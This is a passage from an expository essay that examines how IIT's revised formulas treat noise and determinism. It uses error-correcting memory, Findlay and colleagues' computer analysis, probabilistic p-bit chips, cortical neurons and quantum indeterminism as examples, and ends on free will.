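Error-correcting codes lower the rate further. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets the hardware repair any single flipped bit in the 72-bit word. Data is lost only if two bits of the same word flip before the next repair. At the assumed rate, with independent flips and one repair per day, the chance that a word is corrupted in a day falls about a billionfold, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

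Protection in the field is less complete. The storage company NetApp studied 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months, and checksums revealed more than 400,000 cases of corrupted data. The controllers that manage redundant disks had missed 30,000 of them.

An error-correcting code leaves the matrix row of each individual cell almost unchanged, since the cell still flips as often as before. It makes the 72 cells more reliable as a group, so its effect appears only in a coarser-grained matrix. The code also doesn't protect the gates that do the computing. Mitra and colleagues note that safety-critical systems protect these by duplicating or triplicating parts of the hardware, which takes extra energy, time and chip area that are hard to accommodate in ordinary computers.

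### The same error rate in both versions

At an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵, a copying unit's 2023 φ_s is less than 10⁻²⁴ below 1 ibit. Its 2026 φ_s, which differentiation sets at about 1.44 times the error rate, is 4 × 10⁻²⁵ ibits. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the unit's reliability to 1, so a program that stores this probability directly would return exactly zero for the 2026 φ_s.

Noise helps a ring of copying units most when the error rate is about 0.69 divided by the number of units. This gives the size of ring for which each error rate would be ideal:

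| Source of error | Error rate per step | φ_s of one unit, 2026 (ibits) | Units in the ideal ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 350 mV margin | about 10⁻³²³ | about 10⁻³²³ | about 10³²³ |
| Soft errors, assumed rate | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Every unit as bad as the faulty gate | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

A large processor has roughly a hundred billion transistors. Even if each were a copying unit in a single ring, the soft errors in the table would give the ring a φ_s of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ ibits. Reaching the optimum would take 25 trillion such chips joined into one ring.

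A chip also differs from a ring in how its parts are connected. While nothing is being written to a memory bit, its next state depends only on its current state, so a trillion idle bits are a trillion separate units. The gates that compute are connected, but often in one direction only, and many are degenerate.

Lengthening the time step also raises the error rate, but too slowly to be useful. At the assumed soft-error rate, each step would have to last about 41 million years for the error rate of an undisturbed memory bit to reach the optimum for a single unit.

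### Exact circuits score zero in every part

The 2026 equations give a stronger result for a circuit with no errors. The whole circuit scores zero, and so does every set of units within it, whatever signals that set receives from outside.

Take any such set, S, and hold all the other units at their current values, as IIT does to find effects. Every unit in S follows its rule exactly, so the product of their probabilities is 1 for one next state of S and 0 for all the others. There are two cases:

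- If S could have reached a different state from some other present state, the certain next state has a baseline below 1. Its specification is positive and no other state's is, so it is the effect state. Its differentiation is −log₂ 1 = 0.
- If S goes to the same state whatever its present state, the baseline is also 1. Differentiation is again 0, and so is specification.

In both cases the effect side contributes a zero, so φ_s is zero.

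The derivation requires only that the units inside S be exact. A noisy unit elsewhere in the circuit does not change the result for S, because IIT fixes that unit's current value when it assesses S's effects. If one gate in an otherwise perfect processor errs at random, every candidate without that gate still scores zero.

Grouping units into larger ones can change the result. For example, a ring of five exact bits, in which four copy their neighbour and the fifth inverts it, has a φ_s of zero at the grain of the bits. The five bits can also be treated as one larger unit that is on when at least three of them are on. Of the 16 arrangements that count as on, 10 lead to another that does. If the arrangements are weighted equally, the larger unit keeps its value with probability 0.625, and the formula for a copying unit gives it a φ_s of 0.20 ibits. The uncertainty arises only because the larger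 unit's state doesn't specify the arrangement of the bits.

But IIT accepts a group as a unit only if its parts, treated as a system, have a higher φ_s than any smaller system among them, as Mayner and colleagues explain. The exact ring has a φ_s of zero, which cannot be higher than that of any smaller system, so on a literal reading the group fails and the 0.20 ibits do not count. Tononi and Boly's forthcoming overview of IIT, *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, also excludes full determinism in the smallest units, because it requires each one to have a non-zero probability of both its states.

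If each bit instead errs once in 10²⁵ steps, the ring's φ_s is 7 × 10⁻²⁵ ibits, and every smaller set scores zero because removing a bit breaks the loop. The group now passes the test and scores 0.20 ibits as a single unit. Under these rules, a coarse description can provide alternatives only if the parts err at least occasionally, as the parts of real chips do.

### On what grounds Findlay and colleagues deny consciousness to a computer

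The best-known IIT analysis of a digital computer, by Findlay and colleagues, examines a 117-unit machine that simulates the four-unit network PQRS by looking up its transitions. The analysis does not involve the machine's error rate. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the machine works. The program registers hold PQRS's transition table, and the data registers hold the simulated state. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses that state to select the next state from the table. A clock then lets the data registers take the new value. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer.

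PQRS is a single complex under the formulas used. Across its states, the computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of no more than 6. When the researchers replaced PQRS as the target with WXYZ, a four-unit network that follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells, the target's structure of distinctions and relations changed substantially, while the computer's structures stayed much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will from Tononi's group, therefore calls the computer an aggregate of "dust" with no existence of its own.

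Marshall, Findlay and colleagues also analyzed the computer at coarser grains, treating parts of it as black boxes. This did not reproduce PQRS's structure either, because the units that IIT's rules allow do not correspond to the simulated ones, and because the architecture sends its signals through bottlenecks. They say that larger computers of the same design would fragment in the same way. They limit their conclusion to conventional stored-program machines, leaving open whether other kinds of hardware could be conscious.

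The argument has always rested on wiring. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many small complexes, because each digital gate connects to few others. Albantakis and colleagues compare three deterministic three-unit systems that go through equivalent sequences of states and produce the same outputs. In one of them, the first unit has only one-way connections to the other two, so the system has a φ_s of zero and splits into two complexes.

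Findlay and colleagues used the 2023 formulas and deterministic units, so noise plays no part in their result. Under the 2026 formulas, the computer and its 24 fragments score zero at the grain of the gates, but PQRS also scores zero, so the paper's central contrast between them disappears.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues list differentiation among IIT's requirements but still present the deterministic system PQRS as a complex. They propose adding random behaviour to both the simulated system and the hardware that simulates it, but as future work on brain-like chips.

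A very small error rate would probably restore the contrast, because it would raise PQRS's φ_s above zero while leaving the computer's wiring unchanged. If some part of the machine, such as its clock, drives the rest but receives no input from it, cutting that part's inputs from the rest makes no difference at any error rate, so the whole still has a φ_s of zero. Some cuts also make no difference only in certain states. An AND gate with one input at 0 has the same output probabilities whatever its other input is, so cutting that other input causes no loss on the effect side.

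The argument from bottlenecks is less secure. Under the 2023 formulas, a bottleneck gives a large group a weak cut, so the compact modules inside it score higher. Under the 2026 formulas, when errors are extremely rare, differentiation limits φ_s instead, which favours the larger group, as in the six-unit threshold network at high K. At the assumed soft-error rate, the limit for all 117 units is about 5 × 10⁻²³ ibits. A large group would score higher than its own modules whenever the loss from its weakest cut exceeded that limit, as it would for most bottlenecks. The group would still split only if some connections carried no influence, or if degeneracy were so extreme that the loss on the cause side almost vanished. The 2026 formulas might therefore find fewer and larger complexes in a nearly exact computer than the 24 that Findlay and colleagues found. Their published analysis does not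 settle how large those complexes, or their Φ, would be.

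## Probabilistic hardware and biological neurons

Ordinary chips err so rarely that their bits have almost no φ_s under the 2026 formulas, but some engineers now build circuits that are random on purpose. Optimisation and image generation can need huge quantities of random numbers, which an ordinary processor has to compute. *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the circuits for this contain thousands of transistors. A device that fluctuates by itself can be far smaller. *Metrics for spin-based computing* (2025) projects that a magnetic device would need about 10,000 times fewer transistors than a high-quality digital generator.

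### How a probabilistic bit works

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a unit that keeps switching at random between 0 and 1. Its input determines how much of the time it spends in each state. Yoon, Caçoilo and colleagues (2026), in *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit*, built magnetic p-bits on top of an ordinary silicon chip. They work like this:

1. A magnetic tunnel junction has two thin magnetic layers with an insulating barrier between them. Its electrical resistance is low when the layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions.
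2. Memory chips use junctions that hold their magnetisation for years. In a p-bit, the energy needed to flip one layer is so low that heat flips it back and forth.
3. A transistor in series with the junction controls the current through it. Changing the current changes the share of time that the junction spends in each state.
4. The changing resistance makes a voltage jump up and down by about 100 millivolts. An inverter amplifies the jumps into a digital 0 or 1.

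When Yoon and colleagues raised the input from 0.5 to 0.8 volts, the average output of one p-bit followed an S-shaped curve. The curve ended at 0.45 volts instead of 0 because of flaws in the transistors.

The usual idealisation of this curve is the logistic function. Aadit, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, take the hyperbolic tangent of the input I, which lies between −1 and 1, and add a random number from the same range. The p-bit becomes 1 if the sum is positive. It follows that:

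p(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2I))

This is the rule for threshold units, with 2I in place of K times the weighted sum. The polymer device in *Polymer-based probabilistic bits for thermodynamic computing* (2025) also has a logistic response, so the rule is not specific to magnets.

### Three input strengths

With an input of 0.5, a p-bit's next state is 1 with probability 0.731 and 0 with probability 0.269. If an experimenter holds the input at that value, the two rows of the p-bit's matrix are identical, because its next state does not depend on its present state. The baseline then equals the transition probability, so specification is zero. The same is true at every other input strength.

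The input has to come from within the system to count. In the simplest case, the p-bit feeds its own output back, so that its input is +I when it is at 1 and −I when it is at 0. The baseline is then one half, and these are the values when the p-bit is at 1:

| Input strength I | Next is 1 (selectivity) | Next is 0 | Specification (ibits) | Differentiation (ibits) | φ_s, 2026 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
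| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.401 | 0.452 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.956 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

A p-bit reaches the optimal reliability of 0.744 at an input strength of about 0.53. A designer can therefore set a p-bit to the optimum by choosing a voltage or a connection weight, which is impossible with an ordinary gate at full voltage. Strong inputs make the p-bit nearly exact.

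### The p-bit's own memory

The logistic rule describes a p-bit that resamples its state at every step. A physical p-bit keeps its state until a fluctuation flips it, so if the step is short, its next state also depends on its current one.

*A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes X0, a test chip from the company Extropic, whose p-bits consist only of transistors. The correlation between a p-bit's present and later output decays as e^(−t/τ₀), where τ₀ is about 100 nanoseconds. In other p-bit designs for the same manufacturing process, τ₀ ranges from about 1 nanosecond to 1 millisecond.

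If the p-bit has no bias and flips at a constant rate, the probability that it is in the same state after a time t is (1 + e^(−t/τ₀))/2. It is then a copying unit whose reliability depends on the length of the step:

| Step | Reliability | φ_s, 2026 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ns | 0.952 | 0.070 |
| 72 ns | 0.744 | 0.427 |
| 300 ns | 0.525 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 ns | 0.50002 | 0.00003 |

At a time step of 72 nanoseconds, an isolated p-bit with no feedback wire has the highest φ_s a copying unit can have. Because IIT uses the grain with the highest score, a chip full of unconnected p-bits could count as many one-unit entities.

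### The chips so far

P-bits have to influence one another to do useful work. In a Boltzmann machine, each p-bit's input is a weighted sum of its neighbours' states. The network spends most of its time in the combinations of states that best fit the weights, which may represent good solutions to a problem or plausible images.

In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) measured an all-transistor random circuit for such a network but only simulated the complete machine. *p-Circuits* (Li, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) and *A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With In-situ hardware Aware Learning* (2025) describe working chips that use pseudo-random numbers, which are computed by a fixed rule. Aadit and colleagues also use pseudo-random numbers, on 18 programmable chips.

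| Machine | Source of randomness | Size | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Magnetic junctions | 150 complete p-bit circuits on a chip | Most junctions hold a state for milliseconds |
| Jelinčič and colleagues | Noise in transistors | Test circuit | About 5 million flips per second |
| *A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With In-situ hardware Aware Learning* | Pseudo-random numbers | 440 p-bits in 0.44 mm² | Number generators clocked at 200 MHz |
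| Li and colleagues | Pseudo-random numbers | 1,440 p-bits | 720 million updates per second |
| Aadit and colleagues | Pseudo-random numbers | 1,000,000 p-bits | 1 trillion updates per second |

The flip rate for the transistor circuit follows from its 100-nanosecond memory, if it flips at a constant rate. The update rates of the two largest machines are higher than their flip rates, because an update often leaves the state unchanged. For example, a p-bit with an input of 2 that already agrees with its input flips in fewer than 2% of its updates.

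Machines that use physical randomness have so far been small. *Metrics for spin-based computing* mentions a magnetic machine of 80 p-bits, and *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine* (2025) describes one with 250 junctions. The second paper projects about 10¹⁵ flips per second for an array of a million bits, based on 4-nanosecond switching in a single junction. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents a newer transistor chip, Z1, in which each p-bit has 16 adjustable connections.

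Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, often use pseudo-random numbers as well. Intel's Loihi, for example, can add them to a neuron's input current or membrane voltage.

Freitas and colleagues built circuits whose output is a fluctuating voltage instead of a 0 or 1. From their fitted model, they calculate a correlation time as short as 1 nanosecond and an energy of 15 attojoules (15 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) per random sample. Both difficulties that Barrett and colleagues raise apply to such a circuit, since its voltage varies continuously and it has a memory. About 70% of the measured signal power came from thermal noise. Most of the rest came from slow changes in the transistors' conductivity, which researchers usually attribute to defects that trap and release charge. The state of these traps affects later voltages.

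The number of p-bits in a machine can also differ from the number of physical units that behave like p-bits. In Li and colleagues' chip, the 1,440 p-bits are values in memory, and 72 circuits take turns updating them. In one demonstration with X0, a calibrated p-bit supplied 20,000 random samples for a simulated ring of eight units, but software applied the ring's weights. The ring had no physical wiring, so its matrix gives no information about the hardware's φ_s.

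### Randomness without the right wiring

Two p-bits, A and B, are both at 1, and every connection has a strength of 0.5. One can wire them in three ways:

- **Mutual:** A and B each follow the other. The pair's φ_s is 0.586 ibits.
- **Feed-forward:** A follows itself and B follows A. The pair has 0.36 ibits of intrinsic information, but its φ_s is zero, because cutting the inputs that A could receive from B changes nothing.
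- **Separable:** each follows itself. The pair's φ_s is zero, although each p-bit alone has 0.401 ibits.

In all three cases, each p-bit stays at 1 with probability 0.731 and the pair's effect differentiation is 0.904 ibits, so the predictions do not show the difference between the cases, as in Tanabe's three-unit example. Randomness removes the problem that exact systems have under the 2026 formulas, but it does not supply the connections that φ_s requires.

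Some probabilistic machines have such wiring by design. Li and colleagues trained a series of p-bit layers, each feeding the next, to turn a random image into a recognisable one. A network like this has a φ_s of zero as a whole, however noisy its units are. In a control experiment, Aadit and colleagues disconnected the links between chips in a six-chip machine. The p-bits on each chip kept working on their own part of the problem, and their updates were as random as before, but the machine was now separable into six unconnected groups.

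Boltzmann machines look better suited to integration because their connections run both ways, but the way clocked chips update them creates a further problem. Two connected p-bits must not update at the same moment, or each would respond to a value that the other is about to replace. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore divide the p-bits into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, with connections only between the groups. One group updates while the other holds its values, and then they switch.

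During one such turn, influence runs only from the holding group to the updating group. If IIT treats the clock as a fixed background condition, every set that contains p-bits from both groups has a φ_s of zero, because cutting the holding group's inputs changes nothing. An updating p-bit's next value doesn't depend on its current one, so under the ideal rule its φ_s alone is also zero. A holding p-bit copies its value exactly, so its φ_s is zero too. Under the 2026 formulas, the network therefore contains no entity at this grain, even though it is random and connected in both directions.

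Over two turns, the two groups do influence each other, but the second group's new values then depend on the first group's new values. The next states are therefore not independent given the present ones, and the ordinary matrix is invalid. IIT has additional rules for units that span several updates, but applying them to a sampling chip would be a separate calculation. A clockless network avoids the problem because its p-bits can influence one another at any time. Li and colleagues simulated clockless magnetic circuits that take about 50 picoseconds per operation, but note that such junctions exist only in laboratories.

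### How reliable neurons are

Neurons send signals as spikes, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. When a spike reaches a synapse, the contact between two neurons, the synapse may or may not release transmitter, the chemical that affects the receiving neuron. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, give a release probability of about 50% for one type of large cortical neuron in slices of brain tissue, and an estimated probability of about 10% for the same type in a living brain.

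The effect of a spike on one synapse is easy to calculate if one ignores the rare releases that occur without a spike. For a release probability r, the baseline is r/2, so the specification of "release" is r × log₂ 2, or r. Specification is 0.5 ibits in the slice and 0.1 in the living brain, while differentiation is 1 and 3.3 ibits. Specification stays below differentiation until the release probability reaches 0.64. A synapse therefore has the opposite problem from a logic gate, because it has many alternatives but does little to select one.

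Neurons partly compensate for unreliable transmitter release by making several synapses onto the same target. Nolte and colleagues' simulated circuit has about 36 million synapses in 8 million connections, or 4.5 per connection. If a connection had five synapses that released independently, at least one would release transmitter 97% of the time if each had a release probability of 50%, and 41% of the time if each had a release probability of 10%.

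The mechanism that generates spikes is much more reliable than the synapses, at least when its input varies. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Spike times varied from trial to trial when the current was constant, but repeated to within a millisecond when it fluctuated. *Accurate and Fast Simulation of Channel Noise in Conductance-Based Model Neurons* attributes the difference to ion channels, the pores that let charge through the cell membrane. Large fluctuations in the input briefly lower the membrane voltage, which reduces the channels' noise. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025) found in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition* that reliability also depends on cell type.

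Nolte and colleagues simulated 31,346 neurons of rat cortex in detail to see how noise affects a whole circuit. They saved the complete state of the simulation at one moment and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they do between unrelated runs. Synaptic noise alone produced nearly the same divergence as all the noise sources together.

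They then fixed the random numbers, which made the simulation deterministic, and added one extra spike. The runs with and without it still ended up about as far apart as before, only more slowly, so the circuit is chaotic. But chaos does not provide differentiation, because each state of a deterministic system has only one next state, even if that state is hard to predict.

The same noisy circuit can also respond precisely. When Nolte and colleagues repeatedly gave it the same input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, some neurons fired at almost the same times in every trial. This input made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, and less in the deeper layers. Most of this reliability disappeared when the researchers replaced the activity of the rest of the circuit with recorded spontaneous spikes. The connections between cortical neurons thus amplify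 noise at some moments and suppress it at others. These results come from a model, but the researchers matched its noise to experiments.

### Defining a neuron's states

A neuron has no transition probability matrix until someone decides how long a step lasts and what counts as firing. Suppose that a neuron fires five times per second on average, at random moments, and that "firing" means at least one spike per step:

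| Step | Probability of firing |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.5% |
| 10 ms | 4.9% |
| 100 ms | 39% |
| 1 s | 99.3% |

The same cell is thus almost certainly silent over a short interval and almost certainly firing over a long one. If firing meant at least five spikes, the probability of firing within one second would fall from 99.3% to 56%. Real spike counts often vary less than those of a purely random process with the same average, as did the counts of most neurons in Nolte and colleagues' simulation.

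The time step can be too short or too long. If it is shorter than the delay at a synapse, often about a millisecond, a spike has no time to affect the next neuron, so neurons seem not to influence each other. In a long step, signals can go back and forth several times, and the neurons' next states are no longer independent of one another. Neurons also fire less readily after a burst of activity, and if this adaptation outlasts the step, the matrix's present state has to include it.

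Dilution returns in large groups of neurons. If all 31,346 neurons in the simulated circuit fired independently five times per second, no joint state would have a probability above 10⁻⁶⁸ in a given millisecond. Informativeness is at most one bit per neuron here, so the circuit's specification would be below 10⁻⁶³ ibits. At the grain of single neurons and milliseconds, a large cortical circuit as a whole would therefore have almost no specification, unless its current state made one joint outcome much more likely.

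### Gate, p-bit and neuron compared

The gate figures use the soft-error rate assumed for memory bits, and the neuron figures are based on the assumption that the neuron fires randomly at five spikes per second.

| Unit | Step | Chance of missing the likeliest next state | Adjustable? | Limiting term, 2026 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital gate | One clock tick, about 1 ns | About 10⁻²⁵ | Hardly, unless the voltage is lowered drastically | Differentiation |
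| P-bit | Nanoseconds to milliseconds | 27%, 12% and 2% at input strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 | Yes, by voltage or connection weight | Specification below an input of 0.53, differentiation above it |
| Cortical neuron | Researcher's choice | 4.9% in 10 ms, 39% in 100 ms; a single synapse fails 50–90% of the time | Partly, by input and chemical conditions | Specification for a single synapse or a large circuit; differentiation can limit small groups over short steps |

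Calcium concentration affects a neuron's reliability because it changes how readily synapses release transmitter. Nolte and colleagues tested eight calcium levels in a model circuit. Spike times became sharply more reliable as the concentration approached 1.25 millimolar, the level at which the model best matched recordings from living animals. Above that level, the circuit switched to bursts involving all the neurons.

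Mayner and colleagues connect the balance between specification and differentiation to the idea that the brain operates near a transition between rigid and disordered activity. The simulated circuit operates just below such a transition, but computing its φ_s is far from feasible, because even with only two states per neuron, its transition probability matrix would have 2³¹³⁴⁶ rows.

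## Whether thermal, quantum and pseudo-random noise count

Synaptic failures and the random flips of a p-bit both appear as probabilities in a transition probability matrix. Such a probability can mean either that no further fact about the present would settle the outcome, or that some fact would settle it but the description leaves that fact out.

The difference matters much more under the 2026 formulas than under the 2023 ones. For example, a copying unit with a reliability of 0.75 has a φ_s of 0.44 ibit under the 2023 formulas and 0.42 ibit under the 2026 ones. If a modeller finds a hidden cause for the unit's errors and adds it to the description, the unit's next state becomes certain. Its φ_s then rises to 1 ibit under the 2023 formulas but falls to 0 under the 2026 ones.

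Albantakis and colleagues want IIT to describe a system by the smallest units that someone can observe and manipulate, because such a description omits nothing. They hope to account for everything through the conditional probabilities between those units, "all the way down", but concede that practical models will be neither complete nor that fine. In principle, then, a probability belongs in the matrix only if it remains once the description includes all such units.

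### Pseudo-random numbers

The two largest p-bit machines compute their random numbers by a fixed rule. A simple example of such a generator is a 32-bit shift register. At each clock tick, every bit moves one place along, and a combination of several bits fills the gap. With a good choice of bits, the register goes through 4,294,967,295 states before it repeats, which takes 4.3 seconds at one gigahertz.

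Suppose that a unit copies its own value at each tick, but flips whenever two particular bits of the register are both 1. This is the case in a quarter of the register's states, so the unit seems to have a reliability of 0.75. Its score depends on where the modeller puts the register:

- **Left out of the description:** the unit's matrix contains 0.75 and 0.25, and its 2026 φ_s is 0.415 ibits.
- **In the description but outside the candidate system:** to find effects, IIT holds outside units at their current values. The two bits have definite values, so the unit's next state is certain and φ_s is zero.
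- **Inside the candidate system:** the unit and the register together form an exact circuit, so φ_s is again zero.

A pseudo-random generator therefore counts as noise only if the modeller leaves it out of the model entirely. Leaving it out also makes the matrix invalid, because the unit's earlier flips carry information about its later ones. Someone who knew the generator's rule and recorded enough flips could work out the contents of its register and predict the later flips.

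Two p-bit chips can thus run the same algorithm with practically the same statistics and still differ under the 2026 formulas. A chip with shift registers has no alternatives beyond those from rare hardware errors, while a chip with magnetic junctions may have many, depending on whether thermal noise counts.

### Heat

The thermal motion of atoms and electrons flips a magnetic p-bit, but it almost never flips an ordinary gate at full voltage. If classical mechanics described these particles exactly, their positions and velocities would determine when the p-bit next flips, just as the state of a shift register determines the next pseudo-random bit. A complete description of the p-bit and its particles would then allow only one next state.

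Mayner and colleagues nevertheless allow thermal noise to count in some cases. A p-bit consists of many atoms and changes more slowly than they do. For larger units like this, Mayner and colleagues accept fluctuations in the surroundings as a source of differentiation, because these can influence the unit during a long step. They also accept uncertainty about how the unit's own parts are arranged.

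The second source has some support in the theory. Tononi and Boly hold that, from the system's perspective, a larger unit is in one of two states and has no internal structure. If so, the uncertainty about its parts is more than an observer's ignorance. The first source is harder to defend, because the 2026 requirement was based on the argument that a system must provide *itself* with alternatives, and fluctuations in the surroundings come from outside it. *Only what exists can cause* applies a stricter standard to the smallest units, each of which must have an alternative regardless of the input from other units.

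### Quantum events

Quantum mechanics is the most likely source of randomness that a more detailed description would not remove. It gives only probabilities for the outcomes of measurements, and physicists disagree about why. Mayner and colleagues cite collapse models, in which a quantum state that contains several possibilities changes at random into one of them. They also cite the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin, who argue that propensities, the tendencies of things to produce one outcome or another, are part of physical reality. Mayner and colleagues acknowledge that quantum indeterminism is still disputed.

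Under other interpretations, quantum events are not fundamentally random. In hidden-variable theories, quantities missing from the ordinary quantum description determine each outcome. In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in its own branch of the universe, and the state of the whole universe evolves deterministically.

*Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) adapts part of IIT to small quantum systems. It calculates the integrated information of subsets of units, not φ_s, and only for the reversible changes that quantum systems undergo between measurements. One example is the CNOT gate, which flips its second qubit (quantum bit) if the first is 1. If the first qubit starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and the second starts at 0, the gate entangles them. The two qubits together then specify an effect with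 2 ibits of integrated information, and neither specifies anything alone.

Measuring either qubit would give 0 or 1 at random, but the gate itself always turns the same starting state into the same entangled state. The paper predates the 2026 formulas, but if one added intrinsic differentiation to it by analogy, an isolated system in a fully definite quantum state would score zero between measurements, as an exact circuit does.

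Alternatives could enter with a measurement, but there the quantum version fails on the cause side. Infinitely many earlier states could have led to the state after the measurement, and Albantakis, Prentner and Durham know of no method for assigning probabilities to them. They also note that the amount of cause information depends on which quantum theory is right. The last column of this table gives their assessment, and the middle one follows from the 2026 formulas:

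| Theory | Alternatives at the finest grain | Information about causes after a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous collapse | Yes, at each collapse | Almost none |
| Hidden variables | None, if the description includes the variables | Possibly much more |
| Many worlds | None for the universe as a whole | No collapse to analyse, but any entities would extend across branches |

Under the minimum rule in the 2026 formulas, a collapse that provides alternatives but specifies almost nothing about its cause still scores near zero, so collapse models help less than they seem to. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham see a possible benefit in low scores at the quantum level, because larger units could then score highest, as IIT predicts for brains.

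The hidden-variable case also shows that the rule about observing and manipulating units is ambiguous. In the best-known theory of this kind, by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have exact positions, but nobody can set them precisely enough to control a measurement's outcome. If a unit is something people can manipulate, these positions don't belong in the matrix, and quantum probabilities count as alternatives even though the theory is deterministic. If a complete description must include whatever determines the outcome, the positions belong in the matrix and the probabilities don't count. The second reading fits better with IIT's claim that existence doesn't depend on an observer, but it makes the score depend on facts that no experiment could establish.

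Another difficulty is that quantum mechanics uses the same mathematical description, called a mixed state, for ignorance and entanglement. Suppose that two qubits have an even chance of being measured as 00 or 11. Somebody may have prepared one of these states and nobody else knows which, or the pair may be entangled with a third qubit and have no definite state of its own. The pair's mixed state is the same in both cases.

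Albantakis, Prentner and Durham pass such a pair through a CNOT gate and find an effect of 1 ibit. Adding the third qubit makes the state of the whole definite, just as a larger description removes the uncertainty in the shift register. The pair's effect remains, and further causes and effects involving all three qubits appear. IIT excludes statistical mixtures because it requires a system to be in a specific state, but whether an entangled pair meets that requirement is unresolved.

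Degeneracy also depends on the description. Quantum gates are reversible, so a quantum circuit for AND needs extra qubits to hold the information that an ordinary AND gate loses. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham say that one cannot simply ignore these qubits, because that would introduce an outside observer's point of view, and usually cannot treat them as fixed background either.

### If physics is deterministic at the finest grain

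If the smallest units of the world follow exact rules, every set of them scores zero under the 2026 formulas, by the same argument as for exact circuits. Grouping them into larger units does not change this, because under IIT, parts that all score zero cannot form a larger unit. Taken literally, this would mean that nothing is conscious, including brains. The 2023 formulas would still give positive scores, including very high ones for some exact circuits.

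IIT starts from the certainty that experience exists. Together with the 2026 requirement, this implies that fundamental physics is not deterministic. A supporter could treat this as a bold prediction. Experiments may eventually help test part of it, because collapse models predict small departures from standard quantum mechanics. But de Broglie–Bohm theory and the many-worlds interpretation are designed to give the same predictions as the standard theory, so it is hard to see what experiment could favour real chance over them. Introspection and a choice of formula are weak grounds for rejecting both theories.

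The amount of chance hardly matters. In the ring of five bits, an error once in 10²⁵ steps was enough to make the group count as a unit. The existence of a conscious brain could similarly depend on chance too slight to noticeably affect what the brain does. IIT could avoid this by letting a group qualify when it ties with its parts, but then the alternatives in a deterministic world would exist only because the system is described coarsely.

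### Alternatives and free will

Mayner and colleagues connect differentiation to free will, but Tononi's group rejects the idea that people are free because their neurons are partly random. *Only what exists can cause* argues that only conscious entities exist in their own right, so only they can be genuine causes. A person's alternatives, reasons and decisions are parts of the structure of that person's experience, so they exist and can cause an action, whereas the neurons, according to IIT, do not exist as separate entities.

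On the essay's view, having a choice means having several alternatives in mind now, even if only one future is physically possible. Over the few seconds that a decision takes, chance at the smallest scale is unlikely to affect the result, and it would not make anyone freer if it did.

In the essay, a computer simulates somebody's neurons and predicts, before they have decided, which charities they will support. This would not threaten their freedom, because a decision that follows from good reasons ought to be predictable. Free will therefore needs a high degree of determinism. But it also needs some indeterminism in the smallest units, since otherwise nobody would exist to make the decision.

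Tononi and Boly write that indeterminism is "necessary for existence, rather than for freedom". They ask whether a person had an alternative in mind, instead of the traditional question of whether the person could have decided otherwise. They add that indeterminism makes the distant future unpredictable in principle, so it is not fixed in advance. People are then responsible for what their actions eventually bring about, including the kind of person they become.

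This last step gives chance a role in responsibility after all. If a random event years from now decides the outcome of an action, the person who acted has no more control over the outcome than if it had been fixed in advance. The argument needs a reason why an open future makes people more responsible, and neither text gives a convincing one.

Intrinsic differentiation is also only loosely linked to the alternatives that matter for free will. Effect differentiation depends only on how likely the system is to end up in a state other than the one it specifies. The alternatives that matter for free will are contents of a present experience, and the 2026 revision does not change how IIT describes those. A system could have high differentiation without representing any options, and a person could weigh two job offers while their brain's next state was nearly certain. Tononi and Boly's position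 is consistent with this, because they treat differentiation only as a condition for existing. Mayner and colleagues go further and equate differentiation with the availability of alternatives in the sense that matters for free will.

### Does a real physical system have a matrix at all?

The debate about chance assumes that a physical system has definite transition probabilities at some finest grain. Barrett and colleagues object that memory leaves IIT's quantities ill-defined for real systems, and they consider some possible repairs. One is to average over all possible histories with equal weight, but for some processes, such as a random walk, the result does not converge as the histories get longer. Another is to consider whole future trajectories, but this does not solve the problem either, because one must still assume something about the parts whose state is unknown.

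They suggest that IIT may have to drop past and future states and use only the geometry of the present state. Such a theory would have no transition probabilities, so the question of which noise counts would not arise.

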